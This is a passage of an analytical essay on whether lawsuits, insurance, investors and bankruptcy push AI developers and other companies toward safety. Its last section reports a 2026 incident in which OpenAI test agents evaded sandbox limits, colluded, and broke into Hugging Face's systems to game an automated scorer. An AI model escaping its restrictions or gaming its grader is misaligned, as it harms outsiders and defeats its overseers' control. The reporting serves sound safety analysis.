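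Anthropic warned that a catastrophic incident might exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. Its insurance had already failed to fully cover a much more ordinary loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

The prospectus is also evidence that caution can hurt a developer's business. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it might delay, restrict or withhold a model that needed more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position and its relationships with customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company had already delayed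 training a new model for more than a month to protect its models from theft. A stolen model would have hurt Anthropic as well as the public, so this delay is weaker evidence of public spirit than a delay that protected only the public would be.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. In Klein and Leffler's model, a company that believes this would value its reputation for care less, because that reputation is worth little once the company has lost its market.

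Critics thought the warnings were too weak or too narrow. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The business scholar Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders but not the risks the company's products pose to everyone else. Under American law, the purpose of a prospectus is to inform investors about risks to them, so even a very candid one gives third parties little information about their own risks.

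Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest public offering in history. The shares opened 34% higher and closed their first day at just over $97, up about 17%, while the main American indexes fell to seven-month lows.

Investors may still have believed the warnings. A disaster that destroyed Anthropic and the rest of the economy would also wipe out their other investments, so that risk gives them little reason to choose other shares. When Axios asked an analyst at the rating agency S&P whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, the analyst answered "No". Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger could help sales, since companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. Some investors may therefore expect more demand for AI when they see evidence that it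 is dangerous.

Investors who wanted Anthropic to be more cautious would have trouble insisting on it. Its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects three of the seven directors and nominates a fourth, according to Ortutay. An outside investor who thinks the trust's terms have been broken must hold at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year before suing to enforce them (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). These arrangements also protect the company from investors who want it to release models faster. Investors' reactions should therefore matter less at Anthropic than at an ordinary public company, and its safety depends more on what the founders and trustees believe.

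### Staff who resign

Employees can react before anyone has been hurt. They see test results and release decisions that customers and shareholders don't, and a developer cannot easily replace its best researchers.

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which he had joined earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. He had previously worked at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found replies like Hubinger's more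 shocking than the resignation.

Coxon's resignation was an early safety warning that reached millions of people, but it was not very specific. One journalist complained in Fortune (2026) that he had offered too little information and too few "receipts". Coxon was objecting to a race between companies, so customers had no particular fault to demand a fix for and no obviously safer developer to switch to. Ten weeks later, investors bought Anthropic's shares in record amounts.

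A resignation can have more effect when the employee has a better employer to go to. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks. OpenAI lost a leading researcher to a competitor, much as a firm loses a customer in Klein and Leffler's model. Coxon had already moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and was still dissatisfied.

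Resignations can also make a company less careful. If the most worried employees leave, the rest are less worried on average, and fewer will object to the next risky release. Coxon told a newspaper that the safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead, which suggests he did not expect to change much by staying.

### Which failures companies expect to pay for

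Companies' disclosures give some indication of which failures they expect to cost them money. American law requires listed companies to report any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues took such reports from companies that provide or deploy AI and compared them with 1,901 incidents in which AI had harmed someone. They used language models to sort the reports and incidents by type of risk, and a human reviewer agreed closely with the results.

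Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. For example, Alphabet had disclosed the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024. It had not disclosed the type involved that same month, when changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Companies may leave out some risks because they have not thought of them, but half of all the incidents were of a type that the company mentioned neither before nor afterwards.

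Some harms to outsiders appear in the disclosures, including some cases of discrimination and breaches of privacy. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that these victims can hold the company to account. They conclude that public authorities could make other harms matter to investors by penalising companies for them. The environmental studies support this, since polluters lost about as much market value as the law made them pay.

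Customers punish a developer within days for faults that they can see and that bother them personally, such as gross flattery, and for refusals that may protect somebody else. They can't punish a developer for rare dangers they haven't noticed, and they seldom do so for harm to strangers. Some reward developers for chatbots that encourage dependence or models with fewer limits. In the gravest misuse, the attacker is satisfied with the product, and most of the victims have never been customers, so they have no business to take elsewhere.

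## Bankruptcy and withdrawal from the market

A company that loses enough customers, lawsuits or investors eventually closes or withdraws the product that caused the trouble. Economists have long argued that such exits can improve a whole industry, even if no manager in it works out what went wrong.

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that profitable practices can spread even if companies don't know which practices are best. Companies whose practices make a profit survive, whether they arrived at those practices by analysis, habit or luck, and the others run out of money. Rivals copy the survivors, so the result is almost the same as if every company had calculated correctly.

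Bankruptcy and withdrawal select for profitability, so they promote safety only if other conditions hold. Companies must fail because they were unsafe, and before they have done much harm. Their rivals must understand why they failed, or they may copy the wrong practices. There must also be enough companies for a pattern to emerge, but only a handful train frontier AI.

Even when unsafe companies fail more often, bankruptcy can be slow to reduce their share of an industry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the companies in an industry cut corners on safety. Each year 8% of these companies fail, compared with 5% of the careful ones. After ten years, if no company enters the industry or changes its practices, 42% of the remaining companies still cut corners. If cutting corners also saves enough money to lower their failure rate to 5%, their share stays at about half.

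### Cruise

Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, looks at first like an example of market selection. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to Local News Matters' *Cruise fined 500k for filing false report about driverless car* (2024), the car ran over her and stopped, but did not detect her underneath. It then dragged her more than 20 feet while trying to pull over.

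California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. The department said the cars were unsafe for public roads and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that employees had intended the video to show the dragging without their describing it. A bad internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody told the officials about the dragging.

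Cruise also omitted the dragging from a report to the federal road safety regulator. In November 2024 it admitted that the report was false and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine (Claims Journal, 2024). Prosecutors agreed to defer the case, partly because Cruise had promptly investigated itself and offered to cooperate (Courthouse News, *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*).

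General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis on 10 December 2024, 14 months after the crash. In its announcement, GM (2024) cited the time and money the business would still need and growing competition. Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 and taken in less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. The criminal fine was about 1/20,000 of those losses.

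The regulator took Cruise's cars off the road within weeks of the crash. GM closed the business more than a year later, mostly for financial reasons. Market pressure came from Alphabet's Waymo, a strong rival that was expanding into more cities as GM withdrew (Transport Topics, *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*). The crash probably brought GM's decision forward, because Cruise lost a year in which Waymo kept growing. But a careful company with the same losses might have closed too.

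Rivals could learn from the suspension that being less than frank with a regulator is dangerous. They learned how a car should behave after a collision from a recall in November 2023, in which Cruise corrected the software of 950 cars, rather than from GM's reasons for leaving.

### Asbestos and airbags

Johns-Manville, once the largest American maker of asbestos products, failed because its products were dangerous. In 1933 it settled claims by 11 workers with asbestos disease. It filed for bankruptcy 49 years later, in August 1982, when it faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected many more.

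The delay was so long partly because asbestos diseases usually take decades to appear, and partly because the industry kept quiet about what it knew. A manufacturer that paid for better dust control in 1940 was at an immediate disadvantage to competitors that did not, and they could keep the savings for a generation. By 1982 American consumption of asbestos had already fallen by more than half from its 1973 peak, so much of the decline came before the bankruptcy. The trust that took over the company's asbestos claims ran low on money, and by 1995 it was paying victims only ten cents for each dollar of a claim's agreed value.

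Takata, a Japanese maker of airbags, went bankrupt sooner. Its inflators used ammonium nitrate, which can deteriorate in heat and humidity until the inflator explodes and sprays metal at the driver. One burst in a car in Alabama in 2004. The first American recall followed in 2008, and the first known American death in 2009. Takata filed for bankruptcy in June 2017, 13 years after the Alabama accident and a few months after it pleaded guilty to deceiving carmakers with false test data.

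Here too, the more dangerous product won business at first. In 2016 the New York Times reported that General Motors had switched to Takata in the late 1990s because its inflators were cheaper. GM's existing supplier, Autoliv, had studied ammonium nitrate, the propellant Takata used, and refused to use it. Autoliv's caution therefore lost it GM's business years before the dangerous inflators bankrupted Takata.

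Takata's rivals could at least see what had gone wrong, because the fault was in an identifiable chemical. But by then tens of millions of its inflators were in American cars, and some killed people after the bankruptcy. Carmakers were still solvent, so they could keep replacing the inflators.

### Failures with other causes

Many companies fail for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft and other investors, promised to make building apps easy by having AI do much of the work. Once valued at over $1 billion, it admitted that its sales were about a quarter of what it had reported, and it collapsed in May 2025 after a lender seized most of its cash. Other developers could learn about accounting from this failure, but it gave them no information about which AI products hurt people.

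Character Technologies is a more ambiguous case. Families had sued it over several deaths, but the company said it could not have survived even without the legal costs. It had also barred minors from open-ended chat almost a year before it went bankrupt, so the bankruptcy did not cause that change.

An unsafe company can also prosper. xAI raised $20 billion while its chatbot was editing photographs to undress women. In Alchian's account, companies had to make a profit to survive, but an AI company can lose money for years if investors believe in its future. Its survival then depends on investors, and the evidence in the previous section suggests that they care little about harm to strangers.

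### Harm larger than the company

Bankruptcy also limits how much a company can lose, which weakens deterrence long before it goes bankrupt. A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a company treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. For example, someone with $30,000 would lose the same amount from a $100,000 judgment as from a $30,000 one.

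Let p be the chance of a harm of size L, and let V be everything the company has to lose. Even if every victim sues and wins at once, the company expects to lose only

p·min(L, V)

where min(L, V) is the smaller of the two amounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $50 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of harm.

| | Amount at stake | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
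| Society | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| The company | $50 billion | $50 million |

A safeguard that removes the risk for $100 million would save society ten times its cost. It would save the company only $50 million, so a company that considers only money will not buy it. The company would have to be worth more than $100 billion for the safeguard to pay for itself. More generally, this company will adopt only precautions that prevent at least $20 of expected harm for every dollar they cost, because $1 trillion is 20 times what it can lose.

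Increasing damages, for example with a multiplier that compensates for victims who never sue, has no effect on a company that would already lose everything. But a low chance of detection and delay still reduce its expected payment. If victims had a 50% chance of tracing the disaster to the company, it would expect to pay $25 million rather than $50 million.

The limit affects what companies do as well as how carefully they do it. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage. The company may build the plant when it should not, and may also train the operators badly. It also has less reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because part of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. This is one argument for making insurance compulsory.

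Shavell found that negligence reduces the problem somewhat more than strict liability does, again because a company that meets the standard of care owes nothing. The earlier table of care levels, where a $10 million harm justified spending $1 million on care, can illustrate this if we assume that spending on care does not reduce the assets victims could collect.

| Company's assets | Care under strict liability | Care under negligence |
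|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $4 million | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| $2 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |

The company with $4 million takes proper care only under a negligence rule. Even under that rule, a company with less than $2.5 million would find it cheaper to be negligent and risk losing everything. A negligence rule would not lead to proper care in the trillion-dollar example either, because meeting the standard would cost $100 million and ignoring it would cost only $50 million on average.

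### Moving danger into small companies

If small companies are judgment-proof, a large one can reduce its liability by giving them its most dangerous work. In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted production of Kepone, a pesticide, to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes a plant with pesticide dust all over the floor and fumes that occasionally stopped traffic. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company never paid because by then it was worth $32.

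One such story does not establish a general practice. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for one in hazards that cause disease long after exposure, which give a company years to arrange its affairs before the disease appears. They examined how the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980 related to the risks workers faced. When liability law changed in the early 1970s, the number of small corporations entering risky industries also changed substantially, which they take as a sign that large firms were shedding dangerous tasks. In *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, Ringleb, Jay Barney and Frances Edwards also found that firms facing such liability were less likely to keep all stages of production in-house.

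This evidence is indirect. Small companies can multiply in an industry for many reasons, such as new technology or cheaper labour, and a count of them does not show who used to do the dangerous work or whether more workers fell ill.

A later study, *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020), comes closer to measuring the harm. It examines the effects of *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 Supreme Court decision that made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up after an insolvent subsidiary. Lower courts in some parts of the country had already protected parents in this way, so the decision mainly affected parents elsewhere. Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5–9% compared with the others. They also made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing improvements to their production processes, while their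 output barely changed.

The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts, as Shavell's argument predicts. It was moderate, but the legal change affected only one way of making parent companies pay.

### Texas oil wells

The most detailed evidence comes from the oil industry. When a well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it to keep it from leaking into groundwater or the air. If the operator goes out of business first, the well becomes an orphan and the public may have to pay. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). The smallest fifth of Texas producers around 2000 each earned less than about $27,000 a year from oil and gas, so plugging one well could cost such a producer more than it earned from them in a year.

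In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond, a financial guarantee against environmental costs. Insurers charged more to producers with little money or a bad record (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019). The rule took effect for each producer when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when to comply. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could therefore study the law's effects by comparing producers that already had bonds with those that did not yet need them.

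Boomhower's *Online Appendix* shows that 28.3% of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry in 2002, up from 16.5% in 2001, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. Small producers that remained cut their output by about 5%, and larger companies took over many of the abandoned sites.

| Measure | Change after the bonding law |
|---|---|
| Orphan wells per site among departing producers | down 65% |
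| Violations of water protection rules per site | down 25% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases) per active drilling rig | down about 69%, or 51% when compared with Louisiana |

Violations fell among small producers but not noticeably among large ones, as one would expect if the small ones had been relying on bankruptcy. The blowout figures are weaker evidence because Boomhower could not match blowouts to individual producers. Comparing Texas with Louisiana makes it less likely that a national trend explains the fall, though other differences between the states could have contributed.

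The Texas case shows that market exit can improve safety. The producers with the worst environmental records were among those that left, but they left because the law made them pay for their risks in advance. Before that, a producer could profit from a well for years and disappear when it was time to plug it, and the market would not have forced it out sooner.

The law did not solve the problem either. In April 2026 Texas had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). A four-state study summarised by NBER found that idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later, and that small operators were the worst at plugging them. Some of those sales make economic sense, since a small company with low costs can keep an old well producing.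 But they also let a wealthy seller pass the plugging bill to a buyer that may never pay it.

### Start-ups and published models

An AI start-up can reach far more people than a small oil company. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, point out that young companies with little money already sell automated legal advice to thousands of users. In a hypothetical example, a start-up with $2 million advises 20,000 tenants, and one systematic error costs 5% of them $10,000 each. The losses total $10 million, five times what the company has. A human lawyer with the same funds could not make the same mistake for a thousand clients at once.

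Such start-ups are often deployers that rent a model from a large developer. The developer could do what Allied Chemical did and leave the riskiest uses, such as medical or legal advice, to companies that cannot pay for their mistakes. This could happen even if the developer does not intend it, because small companies may take up those uses when nobody else will. The arrangement protects the developer only if courts hold the deployer alone responsible, and courts have not settled that question. If victims can sue the developer too, it has a reason to check what its customers are doing.

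When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can keep using the model after the company closes because they have their own copies. In August 2024 the start-up Runway deleted its copy of an older image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from the main website for sharing models, but users had made many copies and the model remained easy to find. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, as OpenAI eventually withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

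If the developer of such a model goes bankrupt, nobody may be left to sue for the harm it does later, or to correct its faults. An orphan well poses a similar problem, but it stays in one place and somebody can eventually plug it. Takata's victims could still turn to the carmakers, while someone injured by a criminal using a downloaded model may have no comparable company to sue.

### Companies close to failure

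A company that expects to fail anyway has even less reason to be careful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a struggling developer will be worth $2 billion if its next model succeeds and will close if it doesn't. It can release the model now, or test it for three months and risk a rival getting ahead.

| | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of a $10 billion harm | 10% | 1% |
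| Expected value to the owners | $1.0 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Expected harm to others | $1.0 billion | $0.1 billion |

The owners do better by releasing now, because they get nothing whether the model fails commercially or causes a disaster, so a disaster is no worse for them than a commercial failure. Society does better if they test, because testing gives an expected net gain of $0.5 billion and releasing now gives none.

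Real companies do not always gamble in this way. Akey and Appel found that the extra pollution came mainly from plants whose parents were near financial distress or already had environmental debts. But they cite several studies of other industries in which distressed companies did not take more risks. Managers may avoid risks to protect their careers, or lenders may stop them from taking risks. A company short of cash may also neglect safety because it cannot afford it, without any calculation about bankruptcy.

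*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) uses work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric to explain why financial distress can make a company either more or less careful. If an accident is the main threat to the company's survival, it may take more care than is socially best, because its owners would lose their future profits along with its assets. If poor sales are the main threat, it may take less care than would be expected from its limited assets alone, because money spent on safety brings it closer to failure. An AI developer that fears falling behind more than it fears an accident is in the second position, even if it is large.

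### What a large developer has to lose

One objection is that the leading AI developers, unlike a pesticide maker worth $32, are extremely valuable, so a serious accident could cost their owners and staff a fortune. This is right for many harms, and the formula above shows which ones. The table gives the share of a harm that a company would take into account if the most it could lose was its whole value.

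| Size of harm | Company worth $50 million | Company worth $50 billion | Company worth $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $1 billion | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| $100 billion | 0.05% | 50% | 100% |
| $10 trillion | 0.0005% | 0.5% | 10% |

A large developer can pay for all the chatbot injuries that families have sued over so far, and probably for an ordinary cyberattack. If it takes too little care to prevent these harms, limited assets are not the reason. But a severe pandemic or a long failure of a country's power supply could cause more damage than the company is worth, and no company, however valuable, would have to pay for a harm that leaves nobody to sue.

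Much of a leading developer's value comes from expected future profits, so its market price is a poor guide to what victims could collect. A developer worth $500 billion might have only $50 billion in cash and equipment when its model causes $200 billion of harm. If the accident drives away its customers, the expected profits disappear. The owners lose $500 billion, more than the harm, but the victims can collect only about $50 billion. If the business survives, a court can give victims part of its future profits, as happened when Johns-Manville's trust received a large block of shares in the reorganised company.

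The prospect of losing future profits can therefore deter a developer even when those profits cannot compensate anybody. But this works only if the owners believe that being careful will earn them the profits and that a disaster would take them away. A government may rescue a company whose models its hospitals, banks and armed forces depend on, and Trout notes that governments cannot credibly promise not to rescue critical industries. The owners of such a company would have less to lose than its share price suggests. A developer would also have less to lose if it expected a rival to take its market unless it released first. If success would be worth $500 billion, but the developer sees an 80% chance of losing the market by being cautious, the prospect of that profit deters it about as much as a certain $100 billion would.

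## Rare and irreversible harms

Lawsuits, lost customers and bankruptcies all come after an injury, which is too late if the first clear sign of danger is an irreversible disaster. Before such a disaster, a developer's only experience is of releases in which nothing terrible happened and of near misses, incidents that did little damage but could have done far more.

### What a clean record can show

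Suppose that every trial of a product carries the same chance p of a disaster, and that one trial doesn't affect another. The chance of getting through n trials without a disaster is then (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out a value of p if it would produce so clean a record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound of roughly

3/n

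because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 uneventful trials, the true rate could therefore still be about 0.3%, or one disaster in every 333 trials. Bringing the bound down to one in a million takes 3 million trials.

The risk estimate depends heavily on what counts as a trial. OpenAI released seven main models in about a year. If the danger lies in releasing a new model, a year without a disaster is seven trials, and the exact formula allows a risk of up to 35% per release. At that pace, it would take more than 140 years to reach 1,000 releases.

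Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, but a developer can't count each conversation as an independent test of safety, because all copies of a model share its faults. If a model would help a competent terrorist build a weapon, a billion conversations about recipes and homework may not test for that fault even once.

Releases also differ, because each new model can do more than the last. As an invented example, if the first release carries a 0.1% risk of disaster and the risk doubles each time, the developer has an 88% chance of getting through seven releases without a disaster, and the eighth carries a 12.8% risk. Newer models could also be safer than older ones, but the developer can't tell from a clean record whether the risk is rising or falling.

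### Learning about a danger while spreading it

Economists have asked how fast a society should adopt a technology while still finding out whether it is dangerous. Two models of this problem lead to opposite recommendations in some cases, mainly because their assumptions about how people learn differ.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy that can switch from an old technology to a new one, sector by sector. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. The damage would grow with the technology's power, and some sectors that had switched could not switch back. People learn simply by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it a little less likely that one is coming.

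Let μ be the current probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming. Without a disaster, μ falls each year by about

λ·μ·(1 − μ)

In the paper's numerical example, the probability of an eventual disaster, μ, starts at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so μ falls slowly, to about 13% after ten years without a disaster and about 8% after 20. The best policy is to start adoption in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and speed up only when a disaster looks unlikely. If half the sectors could never switch back, full adoption takes about 40 years.

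If the new technology improves faster, by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster progress is a reason to adopt more slowly here because it also makes a possible disaster worse, and a few years' delay is a small loss compared with a long and prosperous future. This holds only when the damage would exceed the technology's benefits; if the damage would be smaller, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

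Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on its use before any disaster could correct this. A charge after the disaster, which is how liability works, would in theory have much the same effect, but Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that companies would expect to pay it. Once the disaster has happened, the charge can no longer change anyone's behavior, so a government might not bother to collect it. Courts are more reliable in this respect because they routinely award damages for past harm, although they can't collect more than the company has.

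In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that people can discover a harm only by using the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. People therefore learn nothing by waiting. He calls the alternative "lab learning", in which people can discover a harm without adopting the technology.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI technology brings $10 billion of benefits a year, with a 26% chance that it also does $40 billion of harm a year. A government decides how widely to allow it this year and again next year, and counts next year's results at 90% of their value. If the technology is harmful, releasing it to everybody is certain to reveal the harm by the end of the year, and releasing it to half the population has a 50% chance of doing so.

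| Assumption | Release to everybody | Release to half | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm appears only in use, release can be reversed | $6.3 billion | $3.0 billion | $0 |
| Harm appears only in use, release can't be reversed | −$0.8 billion | $1.2 billion | $0 |
| Laboratory tests find the harm half the time, release can't be reversed | −$0.8 billion | $1.2 billion | $3.2 billion |

At the start, the technology's expected harm of $10.4 billion a year slightly exceeds its benefits. A full release is still worthwhile if the government can withdraw the technology later, because it gives certainty about next year for a small expected loss this year. If the government can't withdraw it, a full release is the worst choice, and a partial release provides some knowledge while limiting the damage. If laboratory tests are good enough, the government should wait for them.

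Gans finds that the same pattern holds more generally. When a technology's harms appear only in use and adoption is reversible, the chance to learn is a reason to adopt faster. When adoption is irreversible, that chance makes an optimistic government more cautious but can persuade a mildly pessimistic one to allow some use. He adds that by the time a harm surfaces, an industry may have committed so heavily to one design that switching to a safer one is difficult or impossible.

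Gans's assumption seems right for some AI harms. OpenAI's tests before release did not stop it from releasing an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, but users noticed the problem within days. However, Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation, job losses and weaker cybersecurity, which a government can survive and respond to. If the harm is a catastrophe, a wide release reveals the danger by causing that catastrophe.

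Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that risks become clearer with time is also too convenient, for a different reason. Somebody has to investigate those risks, and they acknowledge that early adoption might itself help people learn or make a disaster more likely. For catastrophic risks, going slowly is therefore only as useful as the research done in the meantime.

### Weil's surcharge on warning cases

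Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. It starts from the fact that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims, a risk Weil calls uninsurable. But some of the same dangerous behaviour may also cause smaller injuries for which a court can award compensation. In those cases, Weil would add punitive damages for the disaster that the developer risked.

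Let U be the expected uninsurable harm and p the chance that the system first causes a compensable injury that serves as a warning. By the same reasoning as Shavell's multiplier for victims who never sue, the extra damages, D, should be

D = U/p

Suppose a system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm, U, is $100 million. If the chance of a warning case is 10%, the court must add $1 billion to the damages in that case.

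The developer's limited assets matter less because it pays while it is still in business. A company worth $50 billion could pay $1 billion for the risk of causing a trillion dollars in harm.

American law gives this proposal little support. A legislature could make punitive damages easier to win, but it couldn't override the constitutional limits on them. If a warning case caused $5 million of injury, a $1 billion surcharge would be 200 times the compensation, far above the single-digit multiples that the Supreme Court normally accepts.

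*TXO v. Alliance* (1993) is a partial precedent for counting harm that never happened. The Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case, and nearly all the potential victims of a catastrophe would be outside the case. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says that most of his critics doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe or that his proposals could pass, and that few object on the merits. He may be right, but a judge who takes the danger seriously would still face the constitutional difficulty.

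The court would also have to estimate U and p. If the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster were 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, the surcharge would be $10 billion instead of $1 billion, and a few dozen releases without a disaster wouldn't be enough to show which probability was right. Any authority deciding whether a model was safe to release would need a similar estimate, but a rough one could be enough, while a jury has to turn its estimate into a sum of money.

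Another objection is that a developer can avoid the surcharge by preventing the warnings. Suppose it installs a filter that cuts the chance of a warning case from 10% to 1% but does not reduce the risk of catastrophe. If the court still awards $1 billion when a case occurs, the developer's expected payment falls from $100 million to $10 million, although the public is no safer from catastrophe and is less likely to be warned.

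Weil accepts that this could happen, so he would allow the surcharge only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller injury would also have reduced the larger risk. The restriction is sensible, but it requires the court to make another estimate, and the developer's own engineers are best placed to know the answer.

Some disasters might come with hardly any warning, and the surcharge suits those worst. The table keeps U at $100 million.

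| Chance of a warning case | Extra damages needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | $200 million |
| 10% | $1 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion |
| 0.1% | $100 billion |

A small developer could not pay even the second amount, and almost no developer could pay the amount in the last row. If there is no chance of a warning case, no amount of damages is enough. Weil proposes compulsory insurance to solve the payment problem. Harvard College (2026), announcing a talk by him, described an insurance requirement that would grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Insurance could also help with disasters that give no warning, because an insurer charges its premium before anything has gone wrong. It would not help with risks that no insurer could cover, which are the risks the surcharge is meant to address.

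### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had the sort of near miss that Weil's proposal relies on. The victim was Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could attack software, and had left off many of the safeguards in its public products. It intended the AI agents to work without internet access and mostly without contact with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, without any human telling them to, the agents got around both restrictions, cooperated, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then into Hugging Face's, where they obtained a limited amount of private data.

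The agents were trying to pass the test. At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined records of the agents' behaviour. They found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to defeat.

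OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled the next problem never learned how significant this was. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. The security team blocked the route it knew about, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. By 8 July, agents had found new ways around the restrictions, and within another three days they had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

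Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that on 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, wrote to ask whether its own data was safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On 20 July it connected them to the attack, and it said so publicly a day later.

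The delay was therefore nine days from the break-in, or about eight weeks from the first signs in May. Nine days is much shorter than the delay in any AI lawsuit, but the eight weeks matter more because OpenAI could have prevented the attack by acting in May or early July. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It also found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning, which it had not applied to these tests, would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in.

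The incident also blurs Gans's distinction between learning in the laboratory and learning in use. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first announcement that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it had never intended to release. By the standards of either economic model, OpenAI was being cautious by looking for dangers before release, but the test itself harmed an outsider. When a model can break out of a test, waiting for laboratory results still carries some risk.

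### What the near miss changed

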